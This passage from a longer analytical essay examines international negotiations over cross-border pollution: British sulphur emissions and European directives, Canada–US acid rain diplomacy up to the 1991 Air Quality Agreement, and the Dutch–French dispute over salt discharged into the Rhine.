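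Waldegrave's point about investment depends on the word "guarantee". He did not deny that emissions might fall by 30 per cent in time. Old coal plants were due to close and new nuclear stations to open, so Britain might have reached the target at little extra cost. But with a binding date, Britain would have to pay for equipment if demand for electricity grew or the nuclear programme ran late, so the promise could cost much more than the expected reduction.

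Scrubbers, or flue gas desulphurisation equipment, remove sulphur from exhaust gases before they leave the chimney. Coal supplied about 80 per cent of British electricity in 1983, and many of the coal plants were fairly new, so the government could not plan to close them soon. Officials at the electricity board said scrubbers would add $160–240 million to the price of a large new power station. Fitting them to an existing station could mean shutting it for six months, and often there was no room for them.

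British officials also doubted that Scandinavia would benefit enough to justify the cost. They cited an early estimate from the OECD study that less than a tenth of British emissions came down in Scandinavia. Britain would have to halve all its emissions to halve the amount that landed there. The arithmetic was right, but the officials counted only the benefits to Scandinavia. The same cut would also have reduced the sulphur falling on Britain itself and on every other country downwind.

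British air pollution law dealt only with harm at home, and the inspectors who enforced it had authority to protect only the population of England and Wales. The law required large plants to use the "best practicable means" of controlling emissions, which for most power stations meant a chimney about 200 metres high. By spreading sulphur dioxide over a wide area, tall chimneys helped to reduce levels in British cities by more than 60 per cent in twenty years, but they also let the gas travel further before it came down. Cleaner cities gave British environmental groups less reason to campaign on air pollution, and they concentrated on wildlife, land use and nuclear power.

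### The electricity board and the scientific dispute

The main opponent of scrubbers was the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state body that produced most of Britain's electricity and about half of its sulphur dioxide. According to Works in Progress, the board largely blocked action from inside the government by repeatedly denying the link between sulphur and acidification and stressing the expense. The board was proud of its record, and one of its planners, A. J. Clarke, said that Britain had been the first country to become polluted and the first to clean up.

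The board paid for a good deal of research on the question. Its scientists used aircraft to follow the plume from the Eggborough power station in Yorkshire, to find out how much of the sulphur dioxide turned into acid and where it landed. Others studied what acid did to soils and lakes, and whether pollutants such as hydrocarbons helped to form it. Lord Marshall, the board's chairman, promised that the board would base its policy on the results of a separate £5 million programme on sulphur deposition.

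Some of the scientific questions were reasonable, even though a polluter that pays for research has an interest in finding that more is needed. Nobody knew exactly how the gases became acid as they travelled, so nobody could be sure that halving Britain's emissions would halve the acid in Norway's rain. Nitrogen oxides also formed acid, and Britain was a less important source of those. Ramus describes the evidence in 1982 as inconclusive, or at least debatable.

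These doubts were mostly about how much a cut would help, and they justified caution about an expensive programme better than they justified doing nothing. Changes in the British position also made the doubts look tactical. Lord Clinton Davis, the European commissioner for the environment from 1985 to 1989, complained that the goalposts kept moving. British negotiators first denied that emissions had any effect, and later accepted some effect but denied that it explained damage such as the dying forests. When that became hard to defend, they argued that the damage was smaller than others claimed, so fitting scrubbers to a few stations would be enough. Finally they said that equipping all fourteen plants would be uneconomic because of their age. Britain kept objecting to the cost while its scientific argument changed, which suggests that cost was the more important concern.

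### What joint cuts offered Britain

Economists meanwhile asked whether cuts that benefited Europe as a whole would also benefit each country. In 1989 Karl-Göran Mäler analysed the negotiations as an "acid rain game", in which each country's best choice depends on what the others do. He found that the most cost-effective reduction in European emissions would leave some countries worse off, so the countries that gained would have to compensate them. In *International Environmental Problems* (1990), he argued that transferable "export" rights could produce an efficient result. Each country would hold a limited right to send sulphur abroad and could sell any part it did not use, so a large exporter could earn money by cutting emissions.

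The deposition figures show why Britain was likely to lose from a treaty without compensation. If every country had cut its emissions by 30 per cent and deposition had fallen in proportion, Britain would have had to remove 1.6 million tonnes a year and would have received about 128,000 tonnes less from abroad. Norway would have removed 45,000 tonnes and received 177,000 tonnes less. About 480,000 tonnes less of Britain's own sulphur would also have fallen at home, but Britain could get that benefit without a treaty.

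### Five years of bargaining in Brussels

In December 1983 the European Commission, which drafts the Community's laws, proposed a directive on large combustion plants, most of them power stations. By 1995 each member state would have to cut these plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide by 60 per cent, and of nitrogen oxides and dust by 40 per cent, from 1980 levels. A German official wrote the proposal, which closely resembled West Germany's new law. The member states' environment ministers had to adopt it unanimously, so Britain could block it alone.

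At first, Luxembourg, Greece and Ireland objected along with Britain. The Commission tried to isolate Britain by offering the other three temporary exemptions. In January 1986 Spain and Portugal joined the Community. Both expected to burn more coal, which made them natural allies for Britain, and the Commission stopped trying to isolate it.

The negotiators then made the text easier to accept. The Dutch, who chaired the ministers' meetings in early 1986, proposed a separate target for each country. Britain took the chair in the second half of the year, and Waldegrave looked for a similar compromise. Belgium later proposed leaving new plants out of the national totals if they used good technology, and Denmark suggested later deadlines.

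European Community ministers adopted the Large Combustion Plant Directive in November 1988. It required Britain to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from existing large plants from their 1980 levels by 20 per cent by 1993, 40 per cent by 1998 and 60 per cent by 2003. The original proposal had also called for a 60 per cent cut, but by 1995 and with emissions from new plants included. Greece, Portugal and Ireland were allowed to increase their emissions. Britain was not paid to agree, but the other members in effect compensated it by giving it more time.

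Ramus judges that Britain's targets closely matched the programme it already had. She quotes Jim Skea, another researcher, who complained that the directive did little more than codify most member states' existing plans. She accepts much of this but thinks it may underrate the approaching directive's effect on those plans. One commissioner and one Commission official believed that Britain and Spain had been able to "get away with too little" by being stubborn. The Commission thought that Britain could have matched West Germany, which expected to complete a 60 per cent cut by 1993.

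### Research, Brussels and the sale of the electricity industry

Britain's position began to change in 1986, two years before the directive. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, met her Norwegian counterpart, Gro Harlem Brundtland, in Norway. Lord Marshall toured damaged lakes in Scandinavia. The electricity board then asked for permission to fit scrubbers to the equivalent of three large coal-fired stations over the next twelve years.

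Marshall had promised to wait for the results of the research, but he changed his mind before the Royal Society and two Scandinavian academies had issued their first report, so the research was not the only reason. Ramus thinks that seeing the lakes and forests probably influenced him as much as any new finding. By then there was also evidence of damage in Britain. Works in Progress mentions at least 60 badly affected British lakes, dying beech trees and weathered sculptures, and reports that the board lowered its cost estimate after outsiders scrutinised it. Both quantities on the grid, damage at home and the cost of cuts, were therefore changing in the direction that makes a source state less resistant.

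Domestic politics had changed too. Wetstone and Rosencranz wrote in 1983 that Britain intended to rely on its own coal well into the next century, "if only to keep its miners employed". Thatcher's government then defeated the miners' union in a national strike. Ramus suggests the strike probably affected her attitude to sulphur controls. Her government now had less reason to protect coal from extra costs.

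Britain kept its veto to the end, so pressure inside the Community cannot have forced it to agree. But the proposal stayed on the agenda for five years, through several changes of chair, and Britain had to keep defending a position that the other large emitters had abandoned. West Germany, France and Italy had all joined the 30 per cent club by 1985. The Scandinavians could not apply this kind of pressure under the 1979 convention, because Britain could stay outside a protocol while the others went ahead.

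Ramus argues that Britain agreed in 1988 because the government was preparing to sell the electricity industry. The Conservatives had promised the sale in their 1987 election manifesto and published a detailed plan in 1988, a few months before ministers adopted the directive. Investors would want to know how much pollution control the companies would have to pay for, and they could judge this better from a directive with fixed dates than from continuing negotiations in Brussels. Her evidence is mainly the timing, but her explanation, unlike the others, accounts for why a government that had always preferred flexible aims now wanted a binding schedule.

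The sale made the schedule cheaper to meet. After 1990 the new companies built many gas-fired power stations, which emit almost no sulphur dioxide. They chose gas because it was cheap and the stations were quick to build. The directive let each country meet its target by changing fuels, so Britain could count these reductions as well as those from scrubbers.

### The Oslo Protocol and the fall in emissions

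Britain had always disliked equal percentage cuts and wanted to base limits on "critical loads", the amounts of pollution that ecosystems can receive without observable damage. In November 1988 the government signed a protocol on nitrogen oxides that adopted this approach, but it declined to join twelve countries in promising a cut of about 30 per cent. Virginia Bottomley, an environment minister, told Parliament that Britain would not accept an "arbitrary percentage target" (Hansard, 1988).

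The critical loads approach turned out to be demanding when countries applied it to sulphur. Scandinavian environmentalists, who also supported it, had long argued that staying within critical loads would take cuts of 75 to 80 per cent. In the Oslo Protocol of 1994, countries accepted different targets, based partly on the critical loads of the places where their sulphur fell. The average cut was 50.8 per cent from 1980 levels. Britain signed this time and agreed to cut its emissions by 50 per cent by 2000, 70 per cent by 2005 and 80 per cent by 2010.

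By then Britain had already made the cut it had refused to promise in 1985. Forster (2010), in *Common versus Differentiated Goals in the Face of Between-Country Inequities*, a student paper drawing on several earlier studies, reports that Britain met the Helsinki target without signing the protocol. It attributes this to an industrial recession and notes that British forecasts made before 1989 had predicted a smaller fall. Waldegrave had been right that a guarantee would be risky, since the government did not expect to meet the target when he refused to give one. Emissions kept falling, and Works in Progress puts them 98 per cent below their 1970s peak.

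The treaties probably caused only part of this fall. Ten countries had already exceeded the Helsinki target by 1985, the year they signed, and thirteen had done so when the protocol entered into force. Forster compared the members' emissions before and after each sulphur protocol and found about the same rate of decline. In Eastern Europe, emissions fell largely because industrial output collapsed after 1989. Forster concludes that the two protocols had a modest influence on a few countries and that other causes explain most of the reduction.

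A steady trend is weak evidence that a treaty had no effect. The easiest reductions usually come first, so emissions might have levelled off without new commitments. Governments may also have started cutting early because they knew a treaty was coming, and a comparison of the years before and after signature would miss those cuts. The 1988 directive is more likely than either sulphur protocol to have influenced British emissions, because Britain never joined the Helsinki protocol and had begun moving to gas before the Oslo protocol. The directive set legal limits before the new companies chose what to build, although cheap gas would probably have removed much of the sulphur without it.

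## Canada and the United States on acid rain, 1978–1991

Canada's position towards the United States was much like Norway's towards Britain. Much of eastern Canada also lies on granite, and the prevailing winds brought it sulphur from American power stations. Surveys eventually found about 14,000 acidified Canadian lakes. But Canada was itself a large polluter, and it relied on the United States for trade and defence, so it could not easily threaten its neighbour. It spent more than a decade asking for cuts before Congress required them in 1990. The two governments signed an agreement the following year.

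### The flows across the border

In 1978 the two governments set up a joint group of scientists to study acid rain. According to Multinational Monitor (1980), the group found that more than half the acid rain in eastern Canada came from American emissions. About two million tons of pollutants a year crossed into Canada, four times as much as went the other way. Environment Canada, the federal environment department, estimated that Canada was the source of about a tenth of the acid sulphate falling in rain and snow on the northeastern United States.

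Canada caused nearly half of its own acid rain. Nixon and Curran (1998), in a research paper for the Canadian Parliament, put the country's 1980 sulphur dioxide emissions at 4.6 million tonnes, almost half of it from metal smelters. The United States emitted 24 million tonnes, two-thirds of it from power stations, but Canada emitted about twice as much per person.

Halving emissions in both countries would have helped Canada far more than the United States. If cross-border flows had fallen in proportion, Canada would have received about a million tons less each year and the United States about 250,000 tons less. American power companies and factories would have had to cut some 12 million tonnes, compared with 2.3 million for Canada.

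### The 1980 memorandum and the Reagan administration

President Jimmy Carter's administration accepted that the problem was urgent. In the *Memorandum of Intent* (1980), which the US Marine Mammal Commission reprints in a collection of international agreements, the two governments agreed to begin formal negotiations by 1 June 1981. Until they reached an agreement, they would enforce their existing laws in a way that took account of cross-border pollution. The memorandum took effect when signed but contained no emissions figures. It correctly described pollution as flowing "in both directions" but left out the fourfold difference between the two flows.

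When Ronald Reagan visited Ottawa in March 1981, two months after becoming president, thousands of protesters met him on Parliament Hill with placards that read "Stop Acid Rain!" Pierre Trudeau's government offered to halve Canadian emissions by 1990, but the two countries reached no agreement on emissions during Reagan's eight years in office.

Reagan opposed environmental regulation in general and doubted that American industry was to blame. Smith writes in *Brian Mulroney's Personal Diplomacy* that Reagan blamed Canadian industry for the damage in eastern Canada and claimed that the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens had polluted the air more than ten years of car exhaust had. The United States was also in a deep recession in the early 1980s, and many people feared that new controls would further harm the industrial Midwest.

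### The argument for waiting

The administration usually answered that scientists needed to do more research. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific questions, examined this argument in 1984. It estimated that about 3,000 lakes and 23,000 miles of streams in the eastern United States were already acidic or extremely vulnerable to more acid. Most of the bills before Congress would cost $3–6 billion a year. Electricity prices would rise by several per cent on average, but by as much as 10 to 15 per cent in a few Midwestern states under the strictest proposals.

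OTA agreed that the science had large gaps. Researchers could estimate how much sulphur moved from one large region to another, but they could not confidently predict how far cutting emissions in one region would reduce the acid falling in another. A programme designed five or ten years later might therefore be cheaper or work better. But any programme would take seven to ten years to carry out, so waiting five or ten years to design one would keep emissions high for at least another decade or two. OTA also warned that the extra research might not settle much.

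That warning proved accurate. Congress had created a National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program to resolve the scientific disputes, and it spent about $600 million by the end of 1990. *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee 1998) found that its work had no visible effect on that year's debates. In *Acid Rain*, Laurence Kulp, the program's former director of research, criticized the bills as a "crash effort" that would cost tens of billions of dollars. Legislators acted while the scientists still disagreed, so scientific uncertainty was probably not what had held them back in the 1980s.

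### The envoys' report

Brian Mulroney, who became Canada's prime minister in 1984, hoped that a close friendship with Reagan would achieve more than Trudeau's public complaints. In March 1985 the two leaders met in Quebec City and each appointed a special envoy on acid rain. Reagan chose Drew Lewis, his former transportation secretary, and Mulroney chose William Davis, a former premier of Ontario. Lewis soon broke with the administration's position. He told a meeting of New England governors that denying that sulphur caused acid rain was like "saying smoking doesn't cause cancer", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Aide Urges Action on Acid Rain*.

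The envoys' report, published in January 1986, called acid rain a serious problem in both countries. It recommended that the United States spend $5 billion over five years to develop cleaner ways of burning coal, with government and industry each paying half. It set no target or deadline for cutting emissions. All the money would come from Americans and go to American projects, so the plan involved no side payment from Canada.

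Reagan endorsed the report in full that March. Mulroney called this "an essential first step" but said the United States still had to reduce its emissions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Acid Rain Agreement Bolsters Mulroney* (1986).

The money was slow to arrive. Reagan's budget proposal of January 1987 asked for only $350 million, and Mulroney complained. Shortly before their next summit, Reagan promised to seek the government's full $2.5 billion over five years. He had already agreed to this the year before, as Sports Illustrated's *Playing Games with Acid Rain* (1987) pointed out. The energy department's coal programme also had a broader purpose than the envoys had proposed, although the department believed that several of the technologies it chose would meet the envoys' criteria.

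### Canada cuts first

American negotiators had told Canada early on to clean up its own pollution before asking for an agreement. The Canadian Coalition on Acid Rain, a campaign group founded in 1981, made the same criticism at home. In February 1985 Mulroney's government and the seven eastern provinces agreed to halve their sulphur dioxide emissions from 1980 levels by 1994, a much larger cut than Canada had promised when it joined the 30 per cent club. The governments committed $1.5 billion over ten years, and the provinces met the target a year early.

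Mulroney called this the "Clean Hands" policy. The nickel company Inco's smelter in Sudbury was one of Canada's largest sources of acid rain. In a speech published in Policy Options (2012), Mulroney recalled that Inco said halving its emissions would put it out of business. By his account, the company then began selling the sulphur it captured, and its profits rose. Mulroney had good reason to tell the story this way, but the smelter did survive.

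Canada acted without conditions and so gave up the chance to trade its cuts for American ones. It probably lost little, because the Midwestern companies that would have had to pay for controls gained almost nothing from cleaner air in New England. The policy also made it much harder for Americans to complain about Canada's own emissions, though some opponents found other objections. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Democratic leader in the Senate, suspected that Canada wanted to make American coal power more expensive so that it could sell more hydroelectricity.

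### Coal states and damaged states

American law had helped to keep the dirtiest power stations open. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 led to strict federal limits on sulphur from new plants but left older ones under much looser state rules. This gave owners a reason to keep old plants running, and by 1985 those plants produced 83 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from American power stations. Some states had also required tall chimneys, which carried the pollution farther, as they had in Britain.

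In the mid-1980s Ohio's power stations emitted 2.3 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year, almost six times as much as New York's and nearly 190 times as much as Maine's. Ohio and its neighbours had old plants and were close to mines producing high-sulphur coal. The Adirondack Mountains of New York and the lakes of New England suffered much of the damage.

Northeastern and Western members of Congress proposed many bills in the 1980s, usually to cut annual emissions by 6 to 12 million tons. Midwestern and Appalachian coal states opposed them because their electricity customers and miners would bear most of the cost. Some bills would have shared the cost through a national tax on electricity, but the Northeast and West opposed the tax because they were mostly unwilling to help pay for the cuts they wanted.

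Three politicians could each stop an acid rain bill, for different reasons. Byrd wanted to protect West Virginia's coal. John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the House committee responsible for the Clean Air Act from 1981, blocked any amendment to the act, mainly because he feared stricter limits on car exhaust. Canada could have met every objection about sulphur, and Dingell could still have blocked the bill. Reagan could veto any bill that Congress passed.

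### The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990

Opponents of controls on acid rain lost influence in the late 1980s. The number of miners in the eastern United States fell from about 202,000 in 1980 to 115,000 in 1990. In opinion polls, the share of Americans who wanted environmental improvements "regardless of cost" rose from 45 per cent in 1981 to 80 per cent in 1989. George H. W. Bush, who had a summer home in Maine, won the presidency in 1988 after promising to be an environmental president. George Mitchell, a senator from Maine who had long campaigned for acid rain controls, replaced Byrd as Democratic leader.

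Bush's staff based their acid rain proposal on a plan from an American campaign group, the Environmental Defense Fund. In the final law, Congress set a goal of cutting annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from 1980 levels by 2000. It capped emissions from power stations at about 9 million tons a year from then on. The government would give each plant allowances, each permitting its holder to emit one ton. At the end of each year, the owner would have to hand over enough allowances to cover the plant's emissions, and could sell or save any spare.

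Suppose one plant can remove a ton of sulphur dioxide for $100 and another would have to spend $500. If the first removes an extra ton and sells its spare allowance to the second for $300, both owners are $200 better off, and total emissions stay the same. The scheme thus let companies look for the cheapest cuts under a fixed cap on emissions.

The bill still came close to failing. New Englanders held five of the sixteen seats on the Senate environment committee but only two of the forty-three on Dingell's committee in the House. The Senate committee approved a version so expensive that Bush threatened to veto it, and Mitchell negotiated a cheaper one with the administration in private. Byrd then proposed generous aid for miners who lost their jobs, although Bush had said he would veto any bill that included it. The proposal failed by one vote. Joskow and Schmalensee suspect that a few conservative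 senators supported it hoping to provoke the veto.

Byrd and his allies won extra allowances for plants that installed scrubbers and so could keep burning high-sulphur coal. But the coal states as a group received fewer allowances than they would have under several plausible alternative formulas. Schmalensee had helped prepare Bush's proposal, so he was not a detached observer, though the paper draws on government records for every plant. Both chambers passed the final bill by large majorities, and Bush signed it on 15 November 1990.

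The cuts cost much less than the industry had predicted. A 1998 article in the magazine *Environment*, quoted at length in Global Energy Monitor's *Dispelling the myths of the acid rain story*, reports that some utility officials expected an allowance to cost $1,000 or more. The price fell to $68 in 1996. The article attributes the savings mainly to cheap low-sulphur coal rather than trading, since many companies met their limits by changing fuel and hardly needed to buy allowances.

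### The 1991 Air Quality Agreement

The United States refused to negotiate with Canada until Congress had passed acid rain legislation. On a visit to Ottawa in February 1989, Bush said he would legislate limits first and then discuss an accord. This order kept the administration from promising Canada something Congress might reject. It also meant Canada could not bargain over the size of the American cut, because Congress had already set it.

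Bush and Mulroney signed the Air Quality Agreement on 13 March 1991, and it entered into force the same day. The agreement's text, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Transboundary air*, repeats the main sulphur targets from the US Clean Air Act. The United States accepted the permanent cap on its power stations only "to the extent required by Title IV", the Act's acid rain section. If a later Congress weakened Title IV, the United States could argue that its duty to Canada had shrunk too. Canada confirmed its existing limit for the eastern provinces and also accepted a permanent national cap of 3.2 million tonnes from 2000. Canada, the victim state, therefore took on more new sulphur commitments in the treaty than the United States, the source state.

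The agreement gave Canada some rights that the American law had not. Each government had to notify the other before approving projects likely to cause significant pollution across the border and, if asked, consult about changes in its own laws that would affect that pollution. A joint committee would report on progress at least every two years. Neither country could veto the other's decisions, and either could leave the agreement with a year's notice.

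### How much Canadian pressure mattered

The agreement clearly recorded a decision that Congress had already made. It is harder to say whether Congress would have made that decision without Canada. *Fortuitous consequence*, an article in the *Policy Studies Journal*, argues that domestic politics in both countries was the main obstacle to an agreement, and that growing public alarm about air quality gave Bush the support he needed to act. The timing fits this view. Canada had been making much the same demand since the late 1970s, and the United States changed its answer only after it had a new president and a new Senate leader.

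Canada helped make acid rain an issue in Washington. Joskow and Schmalensee attribute the issue's rise after 1977 to environmental groups, the northeastern states and "especially" Canadian objections. Their account is useful evidence because they were mainly studying how Congress divided the emission allowances and had no obvious reason to exaggerate Canada's role.

The evidence that Mulroney's friendships helped is weaker. In his speech, Mulroney says that before a lunch in Ottawa in 1987, Reagan told his national security adviser that they ought to "do something for Brian". Reagan then rewrote that afternoon's address to Parliament to say that he would consider an agreement on acid rain. The change led to no cuts while Reagan was president. David Hawkins, an American environmental lawyer whom Smith cites, thought the friendships had set the cause back by years. Each small concession let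 Mulroney claim a success at home and let American opponents of controls say that the government was already acting.

Canada and the United States were negotiating a free trade agreement at the time, and Mulroney could have tied acid rain to it. He threatened to end the trade talks over how the two countries would settle trade disputes, and the Americans gave way, but Smith describes no such threat over acid rain. Carrying one out would have hurt Canada, which had a great deal to lose if the talks collapsed.

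The Canadian Coalition on Acid Rain lobbied Congress directly. Adèle Hurley ran its Washington office and built a network with American environmental groups. Its backers included cottagers, outdoor enthusiasts and businesses. New England members of Congress described Midwesterners who had changed their minds about acid rain, since many of them took summer holidays in Canada. The coalition also criticised Mulroney, and in 1988 the Canadian government threatened to cut off its funding unless it stopped.

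Hurley's campaign had an advantage that Norway's campaign in Britain lacked. The same sulphur was also damaging lakes in the American Northeast, which had its own votes in Congress, and Maine had as many senators as Ohio. Canadians could supply evidence and publicity to the region's members of Congress, who could write bills and vote on them. The alliance had limits, since the Northeast would not pay the Midwest to clean up and no American senator needed a treaty with Canada to protect Maine's lakes. But any law strong enough to protect those lakes would also reduce the sulphur reaching Canada.

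## The Netherlands, France and salt in the Rhine

Salt from mines in Alsace flowed down the Rhine to Dutch waterworks and greenhouses. Because the Netherlands was downstream, it could not send pollution back up the river to France, and it had no allies in the French parliament comparable to Canada's in the US Congress. In 1972 the Dutch government agreed to pay more than any other country to keep some of the salt out of the river, but France did not begin the agreed reductions until 1987.

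### Where the salt came from

The Mines Domaniales de Potasse d'Alsace were a group of potash mines near Mulhouse, close to the German border. The rock they mined was about 27 per cent potassium chloride, which they sold as fertiliser, and 59 per cent sodium chloride, or common salt, which had no commercial value. Each tonne of fertiliser therefore left more than two tonnes of salt. Until 1931 the company piled its waste near the mines in heaps 30 metres high, which contaminated the local groundwater. The prefect, the French government's representative in the area, wanted to prevent further contamination, so the mines received a permit to put more salt into the Rhine (Dieperink 2010, *International water negotiations under asymmetry*). Like Britain's tall chimneys, the discharge reduced local pollution by sending it abroad.

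In 1960 an international working group found that the Rhine carried an average of 265 kilograms of chloride a second across the Dutch border. The Alsatian mines supplied 85 kilograms of this, French and German soda factories 55, and drainage from coal mines in the Ruhr 45. The other 80 came from household waste water and natural sources. By these figures, the Alsatian mines supplied about a third of the chloride, and all the French and German enterprises, including those mines, supplied about 70 per cent. Other estimates of these shares are almost 40 per cent and about 90 per cent.

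The Netherlands drew about 65 per cent of its fresh water from the Rhine. It also used river water to flush out the seawater that seeps into its low-lying western half. People begin to taste chloride at 200 to 300 milligrams a litre, and high concentrations corrode water pipes. Concentrations above 50 milligrams can harm greenhouse vegetables. Dutch waterworks and growers bore most of this harm, although some German waterworks suffered too. Switzerland had hardly any industry that discharged chloride, so it could support the Dutch at little cost to itself.

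### Forty years of Dutch requests

Two representatives of the Dutch waterworks learned of the permit by chance in the early 1930s, after noticing suspiciously large pipes at a French factory. Dutch engineers calculated that the new discharges would add 52 milligrams of chloride to each litre of the Rhine at the border. The news was especially unwelcome because the Netherlands was turning an inlet of the North Sea into Lake IJssel, a freshwater lake that the Rhine would feed.

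In 1950 the countries along the Rhine set up a commission to study its pollution. The Dutch asked the others to freeze the chloride load at its 1954 level of 225 kilograms a second. France and West Germany refused, arguing that the Dutch had salty water because they lived in a low delta with brackish groundwater. They also said that the commission, as a group of experts, had no authority to make recommendations to governments. In 1963 the countries signed a convention that gave the commission this authority, but it set no limits on chloride and required unanimous decisions, so France and West Germany each had a veto.

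By 1970 the Rhine's salt load had reached almost 350 kilograms a second. French engineers had found they could store a third to a half of the mines' waste on land, but the governments could not agree where. France rejected a forest that the people of Mulhouse valued, and West Germany rejected a site above groundwater that extended under its own territory. In the spring of 1972 the tap water in Rotterdam and Dordrecht tasted so bad that residents bought bottled water from Norway.

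During the commission's talks, the Dutch had informally given up the polluter-pays principle, which holds that polluters should bear the cost of controlling their pollution. France argued that the mines could not afford the work alone and were not the only polluters. Dieperink considers the Dutch offer to pay rational because a working group had put the damage in the Netherlands at about 25 million guilders, roughly twice what the country then agreed to pay. But the plan would have kept out only about a sixth of the salt and so prevented only part of that damage.

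Ministers settled the terms in The Hague in October 1972. France would choose a site and start storing the equivalent of 60 kilograms of chloride a second by January 1975, at a projected cost of 100 million francs. The Netherlands, the victim, would pay the largest share at 34 per cent. France and West Germany, the two main sources, would pay 30 per cent each, and Switzerland 6 per cent. The shares reflected both how much each country polluted and how much it wanted the reduction.

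### The 1976 convention and the Alsatian opposition

In November 1973 France reported that none of the sites it had studied was suitable. Storage at the next sites it considered would have cost about five times as much, and the other governments would not pay more. France then proposed to pump the salt deep underground as brine, which was cheaper than storing it.

The governments accepted this in the convention they signed in Bonn on 3 December 1976. The text, in the United Nations' *Convention on the protection of the Rhine against pollution from chlorides* (1985), required France to cut discharges by at least 60 kilograms a second. France would achieve the first 20, about 6 per cent of the salt in the river, by injecting brine 1,500 to 2,000 metres below Alsace. The four countries would share the injection's cost of 132 million francs by the 1972 formula, so the Dutch would pay about 45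 million. France was to cut the other 40 kilograms a second before 1980, but only "subject to an agreement" on the method and the money.

The Netherlands, West Germany and Switzerland paid their shares soon after the signing, although the convention did not require payment until three months after it entered into force. They hoped that paying early would hurry France, but France did not yet owe them anything.

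Environmental groups and local authorities in Alsace feared that the brine would spoil their groundwater. Many people there already felt neglected, with high unemployment and a landscape full of motorways and power stations. The foreign money would pay for wells and pumps but would not compensate residents for the risk. The other governments had promised only to consult about a possible contribution if the brine caused damage that no one else would cover. In December 1979 the French government decided not to submit the convention to the National Assembly, because it expected to lose the vote. The Dutch government recalled its ambassador from Paris but left its payment with France to show that it had not given up. West Germany also left its payment with France, while Switzerland took its money back in 1981.

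France then allowed the Alsatian authorities to choose two of the four experts who would review the plan. The experts concluded that injection was possible and recommended a safer site. The governments amended the convention to allow a change of site. France notified its approval in February 1984, and the convention entered into force on 5 July 1985. The chloride load peaked that year at 360 kilograms a second.

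The injection scheme still failed. In February 1986 engineers stopped drilling at the preferred site because the rock could not absorb enough brine, and protesters occupied the alternative site. From January 1987 France instead stored 15 kilograms of salt a second at the mines and counted the closure of a factory as a further cut of 5 kilograms a second. For the second stage, France proposed to store 60 kilograms a second until 1998 and then release the salt gradually into the Rhine. This would mostly have delayed the pollution, and the other countries would have had to help pay the cost of 816 million francs.

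The Dutch minister refused in October 1988. She thought other chemicals in the river were a more serious problem, and growers had begun to use rainwater and plant less vulnerable crops. *The Chlorides Convention*, a history by the river commission (ICPR), records that the ministers rejected the second stage as too inefficient and costly.

### The growers' lawsuit

Three Dutch growers had meanwhile taken the mines to court in Rotterdam, a route that did not depend on the French parliament. They sued in 1974 with the support of the environmental foundation Reinwater, and the case is known by the name of one of their businesses, G. J. Bier.

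Before the court could consider the salt, it had to establish whether it had jurisdiction over a French company. A European convention let plaintiffs sue in the "place where the harmful event occurred" (ICLR, *Handelskwekerij G. J. Bier B.V. and Another v. Mines de Potasse d'Alsace*). That could mean Alsace, where the mines discharged the salt, or the Dutch greenhouses where it did the damage. In *Handelskwekerij G. J. Bier BV v Mines de potasse d’Alsace SA*, the European Court of Justice ruled on 30 November 1976 that the phrase covered both places and that the plaintiffs could choose between them. The four governments and Luxembourg signed the Rhine convention three days later.

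The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in September 1988 that the mines had acted unlawfully towards the growers, because people downstream may in principle expect that no one will pollute a river excessively with large discharges (summarised with commentary in Schultsz and Nieuwenhuis 1989, *NJ 1989, 743*). The French permit was no defence to the growers' claim. The Rhine convention was no defence either, since it created obligations only for states.

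The court also held the mines liable for the same share of the damage as their share of the salt, because the growers' yields fell in proportion to the salt in their water. Most of the claim was for desalination equipment. The mines argued that the growers would have bought it anyway because of salt from other sources, but the court held that the growers had bought it partly because of the mines' discharges, and that this was enough to make the mines liable.

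The growers could measure salt in a single river and trace a known share of it to one company. Sweden would have found this much harder with acid rain. Unlike the United States in the Trail case, the growers also did not need a special agreement from the other government to have their case heard.

The judgment did not make the mines stop discharging salt. The growers had asked the court only to declare the discharges unlawful and award damages, and the court left damages to separate proceedings. If they had asked for a ban, Dutch law would have let a court refuse it to protect jobs in Alsace. *From Sandoz to Salmon* (Villamayor-Tomas, Fleischman and colleagues, 2014) reports that the mines compensated the growers in 1987, a year before the final judgment. It also lists a settlement with the growers and Reinwater in 1998, and another in 2001 between France, the province of North Holland and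 Amsterdam.

These cases strengthened the Dutch government's negotiating position. The Supreme Court ruled less than three weeks before the 1988 ministers' meeting, and Dieperink cites the growers' success as one reason the minister could refuse the French plan.

In *New International Legal Developments Concerning the Pollution of the Rhine*, a 1980 article on the Rotterdam court's first decision on the merits, Lammers urged the Dutch government to take France to the International Court of Justice. The government had rejected this idea in the early 1970s because it was unsure of winning and did not want to damage relations with France.

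### The 1991 protocol

The minister's refusal angered the Dutch waterworks. A company in North Holland was building a plant to soften its water, a process that adds sodium, and had planned it assuming France would cut the salt. The waterworks' association said the government had saved 100 million guilders but forced the companies to invest another 300 million. Under this pressure, the government reopened negotiations, and the countries signed a protocol in September 1991.

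France now had to store salt only when chloride at the Dutch border stayed above 200 milligrams a litre for more than 24 hours. The countries would spend up to 400 million francs on this until the end of 1998, after which France could gradually release the stored salt. They would spend up to another 100 million on works in the Netherlands to divert brackish water from the Wieringermeer, an area of reclaimed land, into the Wadden Sea instead of Lake IJssel. The countries shared both costs by the 1972 formula, so France helped pay for the Dutch works. Switzerland paid less than its share under the formula because it had closed a soda factory.

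Engineers expected the Dutch works to lower chloride in the lake by about 30 milligrams a litre. The Dutch had earlier calculated that a chloride load of 225 kilograms a second meant a concentration of 125 milligrams a litre at the border. At that ratio, the French plan's cut of 60 kilograms a second would have lowered the concentration in the river by about 33 milligrams a litre. By these estimates, the Dutch works gave the lake nearly as much relief for an eighth of the price, but they did nothing for people who took water directly from the Rhine.

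France stored very little salt under the protocol. From 1991 to 1998 it kept an average of 3.8 kilograms a second out of the Rhine, about 1 per cent of the load in the peak year. This average understates the benefit a little, because France stored salt when concentrations were highest. Even so, readings at the border peaked at 305 milligrams a litre in 1992 and 246 in 1997, both well above the limit.

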